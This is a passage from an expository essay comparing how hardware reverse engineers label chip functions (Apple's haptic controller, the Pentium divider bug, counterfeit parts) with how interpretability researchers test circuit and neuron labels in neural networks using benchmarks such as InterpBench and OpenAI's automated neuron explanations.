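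Klix and colleagues worked out Maggie's general purpose without the netlist. Leaked board schematics, the phone's firmware and Apple's patents indicated that Maggie controls the Taptic Engine, which vibrates so that the phone's solid home button feels as if it clicks. They still had to find out how Maggie does this. The study is therefore weaker evidence that analysts could discover the purpose of a chip they knew nothing about.

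### From gates to a working replica

The netlist had 5,046 elements. In 36 places a wire had no source or no destination, probably because the public database for translating the configuration file was incomplete. The team repaired these wires by hand once they understood the surrounding circuitry. An analyst with a wrong theory of the circuit could repair the netlist to fit that theory.

The team first recovered words and arithmetic, using the grouping, bit-order and solver methods described earlier. Software found 35 arithmetic structures, 118 registers and 160 selectors. The netlist contained 5,496 gates after the team split up its more complex elements. They assigned 4,570 of these (83%) to a structure, including 1,319 by hand. The solver could confirm the arithmetic, but most of the other labels had no such check. Klix and colleagues write that the work often felt "akin to groping in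 the dark", and that they sometimes couldn't trace an error to its source.

Control logic was harder. The usual search for feedback loops didn't help, because a single loop in Maggie ran through more than 5,000 gates. The team instead checked by hand which flip-flops fed the control pins of other parts. This roughly located the control logic, but the state machines were so entangled that the team stopped trying to explain them.

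They got around the problem by recording the chip's signals while it ran. A small adapter board between Maggie and the phone's main board let them record every signal that went in or out, and they fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist. They could then look up the value of any internal wire at any clock tick and see which operations ran, even without knowing why the control logic had chosen them. They also compared the simulated outputs with the recorded ones, which checked the netlist, including any repaired wires that affected those outputs.

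The simulation showed that four built-in units perform almost all of the operations on data. Each unit repeats a sequence of steps, and in each step it multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit running total. For every step, the team traced each operand back to its source. At a selector, they followed the input selected at that tick, and at a register, they went back to the tick when it last stored a value.

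The team wrote down where each operand came from rather than its value. If a unit computes 3x + 2y while x is 4 and y is 5, the formula also works for other inputs, whereas the result, 22, applies only to that moment. However, the recordings still determined which steps the equations included, so the equations may leave out any mode the phone never entered during recording.

The team turned the equations into a Python script and checked its outputs against the recorded ones. This is much better evidence than the 83%, because a mistake in a bit order or an operand would usually change the output. But the check covers only a sample of inputs, so it doesn't prove equivalence.

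The netlist analysis took months, largely because the team had to build tools such as the simulator. Reading the simulation results alone took many weeks. The team later automated the tracing and repeated that part on Maggie in days. They agreed with Apple and Lattice not to publish the netlist, which makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

### What the expert added

The script reproduced the arithmetic but didn't explain it, and the team didn't know enough about signal processing to interpret it. They gave it to a specialist, who didn't need to know anything about netlists. Among the parts they could now recognise were several biquad filters, a standard design with the formula

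y[n] = b₀x[n] + b₁x[n−1] + b₂x[n−2] − a₁y[n−1] − a₂y[n−2]

Here x[n] is the latest input sample, y[n] is the latest output, and the a's and b's are constants. A simplified example shows how much depends on the constants. Let b₀ be ½ and set all the others except b₁ to zero. From the second sample on, the outputs are:

| Input | Output if b₁ = ½ | Output if b₁ = −½ |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
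| 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0, 0, 0 | −4, 4, −4 |

The first filter keeps a steady signal and removes a rapidly alternating one, and the second does the opposite. Both can run on the same multiplier. Neural networks also consist largely of multiplications and additions, so four multiply-and-add units would have been consistent with the Forbes guess about AI. The team recovered the sequence of steps and the constants exactly, and these pointed to a motion controller.

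In their account, Maggie first combines two signals from the vibrating actuator. It then estimates the actuator's position and velocity, and finally adjusts the drive signal to reduce the difference between the desired and estimated movement.

The names in this account are less certain than the arithmetic. Klix and colleagues "believe" that the first stage converts sensor readings into a position, and write that the second "appears" to be a known type of estimator. They identify the last stage as a PID controller, whose textbook formula is

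drive = K_P·e + K_I·(sum of e over time) + K_D·(rate of change of e)

where e is the difference between the desired and actual positions, and the K's are constants. Maggie combines a position error, a velocity error and an accumulated error, which "suggests" this type of controller. The match isn't perfect, because they describe the accumulated term as the error in the estimated position, where the textbook formula uses e itself.

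Comparing outputs can't settle these names, because the script would produce the same numbers if someone renamed the variable "position" to "temperature" throughout. The evidence for "position" is that the value comes from the actuator's sensors and helps determine a signal sent to the motor driver. Klix and colleagues don't discuss neural networks, but a language model poses a similar problem. Its input tokens and output logits have known meanings, and researchers have to justify a name for anything in between by how it relates to those inputs and outputs.

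### Checks on known functions

Nobody outside Apple could check the team's account of Maggie, so they tried the improved tools on an open-source design, a Hilbert transformer, which shifts every frequency in a signal by a quarter of a cycle. Its netlist had 1,044 gates and flip-flops. The tools found 7 additions and 10 subtractions and put the bits of every word in the correct order. The team again turned the equations into Python and gave the script to an expert, who this time didn't know what the design was.

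The expert correctly identified a Hilbert transformer and drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one. Some delays were in different places, which doesn't change the overall processing, and the diagram lacked an addition of zero that synthesis had probably removed. The exercise took a few days.

Klix and colleagues argue that this success supports their account of Maggie. It supports the last step, since the expert named the function from the script alone, though this was only one design. It is weaker support for their handling of control logic. Checking the registers' control pins was enough to find every relevant control signal in the Hilbert transformer, but Maggie has about five times as many elements and far more complex control logic.

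Naming is easier if the chip contains a published algorithm. Torrance and James's *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (2009) describes a chip with 12,000 logic gates and built-in encryption. Their company, Chipworks, traced the chip's wiring twice and compared the results to catch errors. It then ran signals recorded from the working system through the netlist and got the same outputs as the real chip. One register had 56 bits, the key length of the DES cipher. This was only a hint, but when the analysts watched the surrounding wires in simulation, they saw the standard DES algorithm running. Unlike Apple's controller, DES has a public specification that fixes every step.

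### Recovering a circuit board

The schematics that revealed Maggie's connections describe a circuit board, which joins separate chips with copper tracks. Analysts without the schematics can recover a netlist from the board itself. The netlist's elements are whole components, and its connections are the tracks between their pins. Modern boards have several layers of tracks, linked by plated holes.

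According to Torrance and James, analysts photograph the board, catalogue its components and remove some of them, then strip and photograph one layer at a time. One phone board in their paper has nine layers. Analysts can also use electrical probes to find the connections. William Loving's paper on rebuilding boards whose manufacturing data no longer exists lists hand probing and optical and X-ray imaging among the options.

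Images and probes fail in different ways, so each can be used to check the other. A blurred image may make two neighbouring tracks look like one. A continuity test, which applies a small voltage between two points and checks whether current flows, would show that they are separate. But a coil or a very small resistor may give the same test result as a copper track, and an image would show the component. Probing by hand is slow because a board with 500 pins has 124,750 possible pairs, although analysts can skip many of them once they know which pins are connected.

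The automotive security project SecForCARs presents a probing robot, PROBoter, as a way to save time and reduce errors. According to SCHUTZWERK, the security company where the robot originated, it has a camera and up to four independent probes. Once analysts know the connections, they measure the signals to work out which wires form a bus and what protocol it uses. For example, a wire that switches at regular intervals may be a clock, especially if a neighbouring wire changes in step with it.

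Most of the functional labels on a board come from part numbers and datasheets. A chip usually has a part number printed on it, and the manufacturer's datasheet describes what the chip does and what each pin is for. Kleber, Nölscher and Kargl (2017), in *Automated PCB Reverse Engineering*, built a system that recognises components in images, finds their documents on the internet and extracts the information relevant to security. They conclude that software can do almost all the steps in analysing a board.

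A label obtained this way is outside evidence, because the analyst hasn't examined what the part computes. It may still be very good evidence, since the manufacturer knows the design and a datasheet can describe functions that would take months to recover from gates. But the datasheet describes a type of part, and only the printed number connects it to the object on the board. It also can't establish what this board uses the part for, as Maggie shows.

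Measurements can test the label. If the datasheet lists pin 8 as ground and pin 3 as a clock input, the analyst can check whether pin 8 connects to the board's ground and whether a clock signal arrives at pin 3. A mismatch counts strongly against the label or the recovered netlist. A match is weaker evidence, because many unrelated chips share the same arrangement of power and ground pins. The label gets stronger support if the chip gives the documented reply to a documented command while the device is running.

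A correct part label may also leave out how the part is built. Torrance and James found that each 64-gigabit memory in an iPod nano was two stacked packages, each containing four 8-gigabit chips. The label "64-gigabit memory" was correct, but anyone who assumed one chip per package would have been wrong.

### When the marking is missing or false

Counterfeiters often print a new number on a cheaper part. In Analog Devices' *Counterfeit ICs* (2012), an employee of the chipmaker Maxim reports at least one inquiry a week about a supposed Maxim part that has stopped working properly. In almost every case the part was a fake, usually a different device in the same kind of package. Customers already had reason to doubt these parts, so the figure doesn't show how common false markings are.

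Teschler (2020), in *Detecting counterfeit integrated circuits without a microscope*, shows a package that should have held an NEC interface chip but contained an Intel chip. DSIAC's *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* gives a similar example, in which the package identifies an operational amplifier, which amplifies the difference between two voltages, but the markings on the silicon inside indicate a different function. Neither mismatch was visible from the outside. An analyst, or a program like the one Kleber and colleagues built, would find a genuine datasheet for the wrong part and could then misread every wire connected to the chip.

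Sometimes the silicon is genuine but of a lower grade than marked. The functional label is then correct, but the part may not work over the full range of conditions in the datasheet. Paperwork doesn't necessarily help, since *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2014) lists forged documentation as a type of counterfeit.

Electrical tests give only partial protection against counterfeit chips. The lecture slides *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018) list standard tests for several kinds of part. The memory test checks that the chip stores and returns data, which at least exercises its main function. The microprocessor test covers key voltages and currents, so a different processor with similar electrical properties might pass. The slides describe such tests as too simple for counterfeit chips and give the test time as several hours per part. Teschler's article recommends curve tracing,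 which measures how the current at a pin changes with the voltage. Comparing the curves with those of a genuine part can expose a fake, but it doesn't show what either part computes.

If a chip has no marking, the analyst has to start from its package, connections and signals. A chip between a motion sensor and a motor driver is probably a controller, but this guess is far less specific than a datasheet. To learn more, the analyst may have to recover the chip's own netlist.

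### A correct label on a faulty divider

Even when everyone agrees on a part's label, the part may not perform that function exactly. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a circuit for dividing numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that it gave the wrong answer for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. The circuit was still a divider, and only about one in 9 billion random divisions went wrong. Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to the transistors.

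The Pentium divides in steps, much like long division, but in base 4. At each step it has a remainder p and a divisor d, and chooses a digit q from −2 to 2. The next remainder is

p_next = 4(p − qd)

The method works only while p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If p/d is 2.5 and q is 2, the next ratio is 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2, which is within the limits. If q is 0 instead, the ratio becomes 4 × (2.5 − 0) = 10, and no later digit can bring it back within the limits.

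The chip looks up q in a table of 2,048 entries, indexed by the leading bits of p and d. To save space, it stores the table as rows of transistors that each match a pattern of input bits. Shirriff read the transistors under a microscope, wrote out the equation for each row, and calculated the whole table for both a faulty chip and a corrected one. He then compared the faulty table with the mathematical limits on q and found that 16 entries that should have been 2 were 0. A division can reach only five of them, so the other 11 have no effect.

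Intel said in 1994 that a script for copying the table into the chip had left out a few entries, and the accepted number of missing entries was five. Shirriff thinks the mistake was mathematical instead. The chip uses a fast but approximate sum to look up p, which can make p appear up to 1/8 too low. The designers therefore had to lower some table boundaries by 1/8, but not the upper boundary of the region where q is 2. In the faulty chip, that boundary closely matches where it would be if they had wrongly lowered it too.

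The transistors are direct evidence of what the table contained. The cause of the missing entries is an inference, but a strong one, because a copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly the entries between two mathematical boundaries. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was really the program that calculated the table, but this can't be confirmed from the chip.

Much of this was possible without opening the chip. In 1994 the engineer Tim Coe worked backwards from a list of failed divisions, inferred that the Pentium divided in base 4, and built a simulation that reproduced its errors. From this he determined which table entries had to be wrong. But no division ever reaches the other 11 wrong entries, so they don't affect the outputs, and somebody had to read the table to find them.

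Intel's correction also shows why a comparison must specify which inputs matter. Besides correcting the faulty entries, Intel put a 2 in every unused entry, which simplified the table's outline and cut the number of transistor rows from 112 to 74. The new table differs from the old one in many entries that have no effect on division, so an entry-by-entry comparison would greatly overstate how much the divider's behaviour changed.

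The Pentium had a circuit for testing this table. It ran through the table's inputs and reduced the outputs to a 13-bit checksum, which gave about 99.99% confidence that the table held the intended values. The faulty chips passed because the intended values were wrong. A formal equivalence check against the same intended values would have passed them too. Random division tests would have compared the chip's results with correct quotients, but a million of them would have had only about one chance in 9,000 of finding the error.

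Shirriff's own reading leaves one discrepancy unresolved. The adder that supplies part of the table's index appears to work on eight bits and discard the lowest bit of the result. When he simulated the divider this way, the bug disappeared. Coe's analysis had required a seven-bit adder. The two designs would give the same result if the lowest input bits were always 0, but Shirriff hadn't traced the circuitry that supplies those bits.

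## Trying the method on systems whose function is known

The team that analysed Maggie also tried its tools on a Hilbert transformer, where it could compare the expert's answer with the official design. An equivalence check can prove one label on one chip, but it doesn't measure how often a labelling method misses modules or proposes false labels. To measure that, researchers need systems whose function they already know. Interpretability researchers need such systems even more, because they can rarely prove a label.

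### How often hardware research meets this standard

Hardware researchers can easily make test cases by synthesising open-source designs, as the DANA team did. Others can rely on the result only if they can repeat the comparison. Karadağ and colleagues examined how often this is possible.

Of the 187 papers in the review, 31 had published tools, images or data. Two of these shared the same material, leaving 30 sets to examine. Two research assistants installed what was still available and tried to reproduce each paper's key results. They spent at least six hours on a set before giving up.

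| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers in the review | 187 |
| Sets of published material | 30 |
| Sets at least partly available | 25 |
| Papers with working tools and a testable result | 18 |
| Papers whose key results the assistants reproduced | 7 |

Seven of the 187 papers in the review (4%) passed, a low rate mostly because 156 papers published no material. Of the 18 papers that the assistants could test, seven (39%) passed. The other 11 failed mainly because netlists, labelled data or scoring tools were missing. This doesn't show that their results are wrong, but outsiders have to take the results on trust. DANA and GNN-RE are among the 11, and the Maggie study is among the seven.

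Secrecy is one likely reason for the missing material. Only 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations published any, compared with 19% of the rest.

Even a repeatable test can be too easy. In their review, Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all netlist methods assume a netlist without errors, although recovered netlists usually contain some. Some methods assume a perfect division into modules, or assume that the analyst already knows which wires are the inputs and outputs. The review criticises the tests of GNN-RE because synthesis had not merged logic across module boundaries in the test circuits. GNN-RE therefore reached its 98.82% accuracy on an easier problem than a real chip poses. The review also lists WolFEx among methods tested only on arithmetic netlists. One FPGA paper claimed 100% accuracy in decoding configuration files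 after testing on a 3-bit adder.

Checking a method against a known design is therefore partly an ideal in hardware reverse engineering, and published work often falls short of it. Karadağ and colleagues recommend shared test netlists with realistic errors and several kinds of optimisation.

### The transistors that stopped one game

Researchers can also use a chip to test methods from other fields. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had recovered its netlist of 3,510 transistors from photographs of the chip. Engineers know what every part of the 6502 does, so Jonas and Kording could compare each finding with the real function.

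The simulated processor ran the opening seconds of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. To find out which transistors each game needed, the researchers forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the processor still drew the game's first frame. Neuroscientists call this kind of damage a lesion, which corresponds to ablation in a neural network.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share |
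|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

A researcher might call one of the 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game a "Donkey Kong transistor", because Donkey Kong fails without it and the other two games still start. Those lesion data are correct, but the transistor belongs to some general-purpose part, such as an adder, and has no special connection with the game.

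If only Donkey Kong's opening code uses a certain instruction, disabling a transistor that helps to decode that instruction will stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that used the same instruction would fail too. Jonas and Kording say that their result is unlikely to generalise to other games. The data support a claim about three programs up to their first frame, not about what the transistor is for, as the label "Donkey Kong transistor" implies. Similarly, the 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect may be essential to a different program.

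Other methods also produced misleading results. Neuroscientists often look for cells that respond most to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, counted the switches over the 100 time steps before each pixel, and plotted the rate against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightness levels, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that these patterns reflect differences between stages of the game.

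They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs had little or no correlation, but the group as a whole was coordinated in a way that the pairwise correlations didn't show. A model that assumed the transistors switched independently failed badly at predicting how many of the 64 would switch at the same time.

Another method compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals, which the researchers compared with 25 known signals in the processor. Some of the six closely followed the clock, and one followed the switching between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but they explain very little about how the processor computes. They are also less surprising because the researchers chose the number six by hand to get the most interpretable results.

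Finally, they tested whether the past activity of one region of the chip helps predict the later activity of another. This method correctly detected the influence of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in being analogue, far more parallel, and evolved rather than designed. But they argue that brains also contain modules that can change their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks, so there is little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains.

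Their study leaves open whether someone could understand a processor from its netlist. They note that lesions would be more informative with exact control over the code the processor was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Chip analysts do both when they fix a part's control inputs and compare it with a reference adder.

Jonas and Kording mention artificial neural networks only briefly, but the problem with their lesions also applies to ablation. An attention head whose removal damages only one of three tasks may perform a general operation that the other two do not require.

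### The neural network that contained MD5

Jane Street, a trading firm, built a neural network by hand and published all its weights as a puzzle. The network takes a short text and almost always outputs 0. The firm's blog describes how a university student called Alex worked out what the network does.

The dates are slightly unclear. The post appeared before mid-June 2026, since it isn't among the posts Jane Street lists from after that point. It says the puzzle was planned "early last year" and released "last February", which suggests a release in February 2025. But another solver's account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), dates the release to February 2026.

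Alex began with the last two layers. All the weights were whole numbers, so somebody had evidently designed the network instead of training it. The second-to-last layer applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For each of 16 bytes, the two layers together calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where v is a byte computed by the earlier layers and x is a stored byte.

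| v − x | First term | Second term, before doubling | Third term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

For whole numbers, the result is 1 if the bytes are equal and 0 if they differ. The last neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its value is positive only if all 16 bytes match. Alex could therefore label the last two layers "comparison with a stored value" from the formula alone.

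The other layers, about 2,500 of them, were much harder. Alex searched for hours for recognisable groups of neurons, without success. He then translated the network into a set of constraints and used a solver to look for an input that would produce a match. He cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by removing neurons that only copied a value and merging duplicates, but the solver still didn't finish. A different kind of solver reduced a later version from 200,000 variables to 20,000 and then made no more progress.

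Alex next reasoned that a puzzle designer would choose a function that is hard to run backwards, such as a hash function, which turns a message into a scrambled value of fixed length. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical blocks, which ChatGPT told him is typical of hash functions. This was only a hint, because it applied to nearly all common hash functions.

To choose between them, he fed texts into the network, calculated several hashes of the same texts with separate programs, and checked the results against the 16 bytes that reached the network's final comparison. Only MD5, a well-known hash function, matched.

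This is strong evidence, since 16 bytes have 2¹²⁸ possible values and an unrelated function would almost never produce the right one by chance. But Alex had tried only some texts, and he knew this didn't prove that the network always computes MD5.

He then noticed that the network output the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. To find the cause, he had Google's AI model Gemini write an MD5 program and recorded the values of each variable as the program ran. He searched each of the 32 blocks for neurons that took the same values in the same order. Some groups of neurons exactly matched MD5's variables, while others held intermediate results. With this mapping, he could follow a long text through the network and see where the network's values first differed from MD5's.

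The fault was in the first seven layers, which calculate the length of the text. MD5 uses this length, in bits, as part of its input. The network was supposed to store it in four bytes, with the lowest first. One byte can hold a number up to 255, and each unit in the second byte counts as 256. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which should become

128, 1, 0, 0

because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network instead stored

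384, 0, 0, 0

and the oversized number then spread through the later calculations. A text of exactly 32 characters has 256 bits, so by this reasoning it should fail too, although Jane Street's account also gives the limit as more than 32 characters.

Alex had now established the parts of the label to different degrees:

| Part of the label | What he found |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The last two layers compare bytes, and the earlier layers compute the hash |
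| Mapping | 16 output bytes, plus groups of neurons that match MD5's internal variables |
| Function | MD5 on the short texts he tried, and none of the other common hash functions |
| Domain | Texts of up to about 32 characters, after which the function is a modified MD5 |

The domain covers almost none of the possible inputs, although its limit of 31 characters is more than half the network's maximum of 55, because long texts vastly outnumber short ones. Even with only the 26 lower-case letters, there are about 9 × 10³³ times as many strings of up to 55 letters as of up to 31. A researcher who tested English words would conclude that the network always computes MD5, while one who tested random strings from the full range would conclude that it almost never does.

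When Alex reported the fault, Jane Street told him it was unintentional. The network's builders had also believed that it computed MD5 for every input it accepts. Ground truth taken from a design can therefore be wrong, as the Pentium's table was, so a labelling method that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

The discovery didn't help solve the puzzle. The stored bytes were the hash of two lower-case English words separated by a space, and Alex found the words by hashing pairs from a long word list. An earlier attempt with 10,000 common words had failed because the list was too short.

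This network was unusually convenient to study because its weights are whole numbers and groups of its neurons correspond to variables in a published algorithm. The case shows that someone can identify a complicated function inside a large network, but a trained network may not have such tidy internal variables.

### Transformers with a known program inside

Building test networks by hand is slow. A tool called Tracr automates the work by translating programs into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which attention heads and layers carry out each step. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. One such program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x.

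*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that networks from Tracr are a poor substitute for ordinary ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no features are in superposition. The researchers therefore trained a new transformer to imitate each Tracr network. The new transformer has more varied weights but is meant to carry out the same steps in known places. Of the 86 transformers in the collection, 85 are based on RASP programs, and the last is based on a simplified version of a network circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task.

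The researchers patch a component of the new transformer and the corresponding component of the Tracr network, then train the new transformer so that its output changes as the Tracr network's does.

This isn't enough, because components outside the intended network circuit can also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three parts that has to compute 3x + 2. Suppose the intended part computes 3x + 2 while the other two add x and subtract x:

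output = (3x + 2) + x − x

For an input of 1, the output is 5, which is correct. Replacing the intended part's value with its value from an input of 4 gives 14, which is also correct. But patching the part that adds x changes the output from 5 to 8, even though that part was supposed to have no effect. The first test did not reveal this because the two extra parts cancelled each other out.

The researchers therefore added a second requirement, which penalises the transformer if patching any component outside the network circuit changes its output. They trained each of the 16 main transformers until it met both requirements on every held-out validation input. Without the second requirement, several components outside the intended network circuits still had large effects.

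### What the scores measure

Researchers use these transformers to test programs that search for network circuits. Given a transformer and a task, such a program scores each connection between components by how important it seems. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effect of removing each connection. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points. Subnetwork Probing learns which connections or components it can switch off without losing the behaviour.

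The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true network circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

On InterpBench's 16 main transformers, ACDC did clearly better than the component-level version of Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had identified by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG.

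Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 16 transformers from an extended version of the benchmark. Besides AUROC, they calculated precision (the share of selected connections that are correct) and recall (the share of correct connections selected), letting each method select no more connections than the true network circuit has. These are the medians:

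| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork Probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

ACDC's ranking looks almost perfect by AUROC, yet it typically missed more than 40% of the true connections. Both can happen because few connections belong to the network circuit, 5.7% in the median case. In a transformer with 262 connections, 15 of them correct, a method could score 15 wrong connections highest, then the 15 correct ones, then everything else. Each correct connection would outrank 232 of the 247 wrong ones, so the AUROC would be 232 ÷ 247, or 0.94. But selecting the top 15 connections would give zero precision and zero recall, because all 15 are wrong.

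The choice of measure also affects which method appears best. When Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC from ten fixed sizes of network circuit instead of every possible cut-off, EAP-IG came first and ACDC fell behind their own method.

That method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network on transformers whose circuits are known and applies it to new ones. It resembles the hardware classifiers ReIGNN and GNN-RE, although Tan and colleagues don't draw this comparison. With the ten fixed sizes, Graph Circuit Learning had a median AUROC of 0.946, but its precision was only 0.534 and its recall 0.462.

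The experiments also show that reproducing a behaviour is different from finding the parts responsible for it. Tan and colleagues measured how far the selected connections alone fell short of the full transformer's behaviour, on a scale where 0 is ideal. The connection version of Subnetwork Probing scored 0.047 and Graph Circuit Learning 0.179, but the two methods ranked the true connections about equally well. Evidently, a selection can preserve a behaviour without containing all the connections that produce it in the full network.

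These scores show whether a method finds the right boundary, which is only one part of a functional label, but they don't measure whether it can name the function. Gupta and colleagues state that InterpBench isn't suitable for testing descriptions of functions in words. Even if a method had perfect precision and recall, an analyst would still have to work out that the selected components calculate a fraction of tokens.

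### From test networks to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues checked whether InterpBench transformers behave like ordinarily trained ones. For 11 tasks, they ran ACDC on a Tracr network, an InterpBench transformer and an ordinarily trained transformer, then removed the components ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The InterpBench results followed those of the ordinary transformers more closely than the Tracr results did. The InterpBench transformers' weights also had a more natural distribution.

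Good results on these transformers are only weak evidence that a method works on a language model. The transformers are all very small, and each performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many at once with shared components. The InterpBench transformers also have too few features to show superposition.

Gupta and colleagues argue that bad results are more informative than good ones, because a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on advanced ones. This is plausible, but their own findings suggest an exception. The InterpBench transformers had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them to meet both requirements perfectly. This would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have in an ordinary network, and Gupta and colleagues offer it as a possible reason why EAP did poorly in their test.

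The known answers also depend on how researchers test them. The training used patching, and only the intended components affect the output when researchers test with patching or replace activations with their averages. When researchers set activations to zero, components outside the network circuit also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their network circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

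Making more test networks is also difficult. Tan and colleagues applied the same training to 30 further programs and kept only the eight transformers that passed their checks. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead distils known algorithms into language models that have already had ordinary training. This puts a known algorithm inside a more realistic network, but the rest of that network remains unexplained.

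Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct or unique circuit from an ordinarily trained transformer. Benchmarks on ordinary language models therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as how well the selected components reproduce a behaviour. Tan and colleagues do cite work by Huang and others that recovered readable RASP programs from small transformers with ordinary training. Those transformers had learned algorithmic and formal-language tasks, for which it was reasonable to expect a short program.

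## Testing labels on single neurons and features

Researchers can't expect a general language model to implement a particular short program, so they usually label its parts in ordinary words. For example, the label "days of the week" means that a neuron is active when the text mentions a day of the week. This claim is weaker than saying that the neuron affects the output, but it is still hard to test because a model can receive an enormous number of texts.

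### How one model labels another's neurons

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this work. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe the procedure:

1. GPT-2 XL reads 50,000 pieces of text, and the researchers record the neuron's activity on each token.
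2. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts with the strongest activity and writes a short label.
3. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, sees only the label and some test texts, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain little activity to predict. For this reason, the team also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix strongly activating texts with random ones.

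They designed a more demanding test too. It replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how much GPT-2 XL's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change when using the predictions ÷ change when using the neuron's average)

Predictions score 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than the average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

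OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

These papers don't discuss netlists, but chip analysts face the same limitation when they identify a part from recorded signals, because the recordings cover only the inputs that someone ran.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 sentences, and all 100 are about dogs. The 20 sentences with the strongest activity are the only ones about poodles. For a label, precision and recall are:

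precision = activating sentences that the label covers ÷ all sentences that the label covers

recall = activating sentences that the label covers ÷ all activating sentences

| Label | Sentences covered | Precision | Recall | Fits among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Animals | 400 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Poodles | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 20 |

All three labels fit the top 20 sentences perfectly, so a test that uses only those sentences can't choose between them.

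Adding random sentences helps only a little. Of the 9,900 sentences that don't activate the neuron, 300 mention other animals, so five sentences drawn at random from the 9,900 have about a 14% chance of including one that does. Even in a test with 50 activating and 50 random inactive sentences, the label "animals" would give the right answer about 98.5% of the time, although the neuron doesn't activate on three-quarters of the sentences that the label covers.

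A chip analyst would look for inputs on which the candidate functions disagree, which here means sentences about cats or about dogs other than poodles. Some recent tests do something similar. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each feature's label on texts that activate the feature strongly, moderately and weakly, on random texts that don't activate it, and on texts that don't activate it but do activate a similar feature. The last group is the most likely to expose a label that is too broad.

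A label that fits only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may also leave out most of what the neuron does. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a neuron's effect on the output is spread fairly evenly across all inputs.

### Retesting OpenAI's best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, retested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To find labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron responded. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. More than 95% of the test sentences were valid in a manual check.

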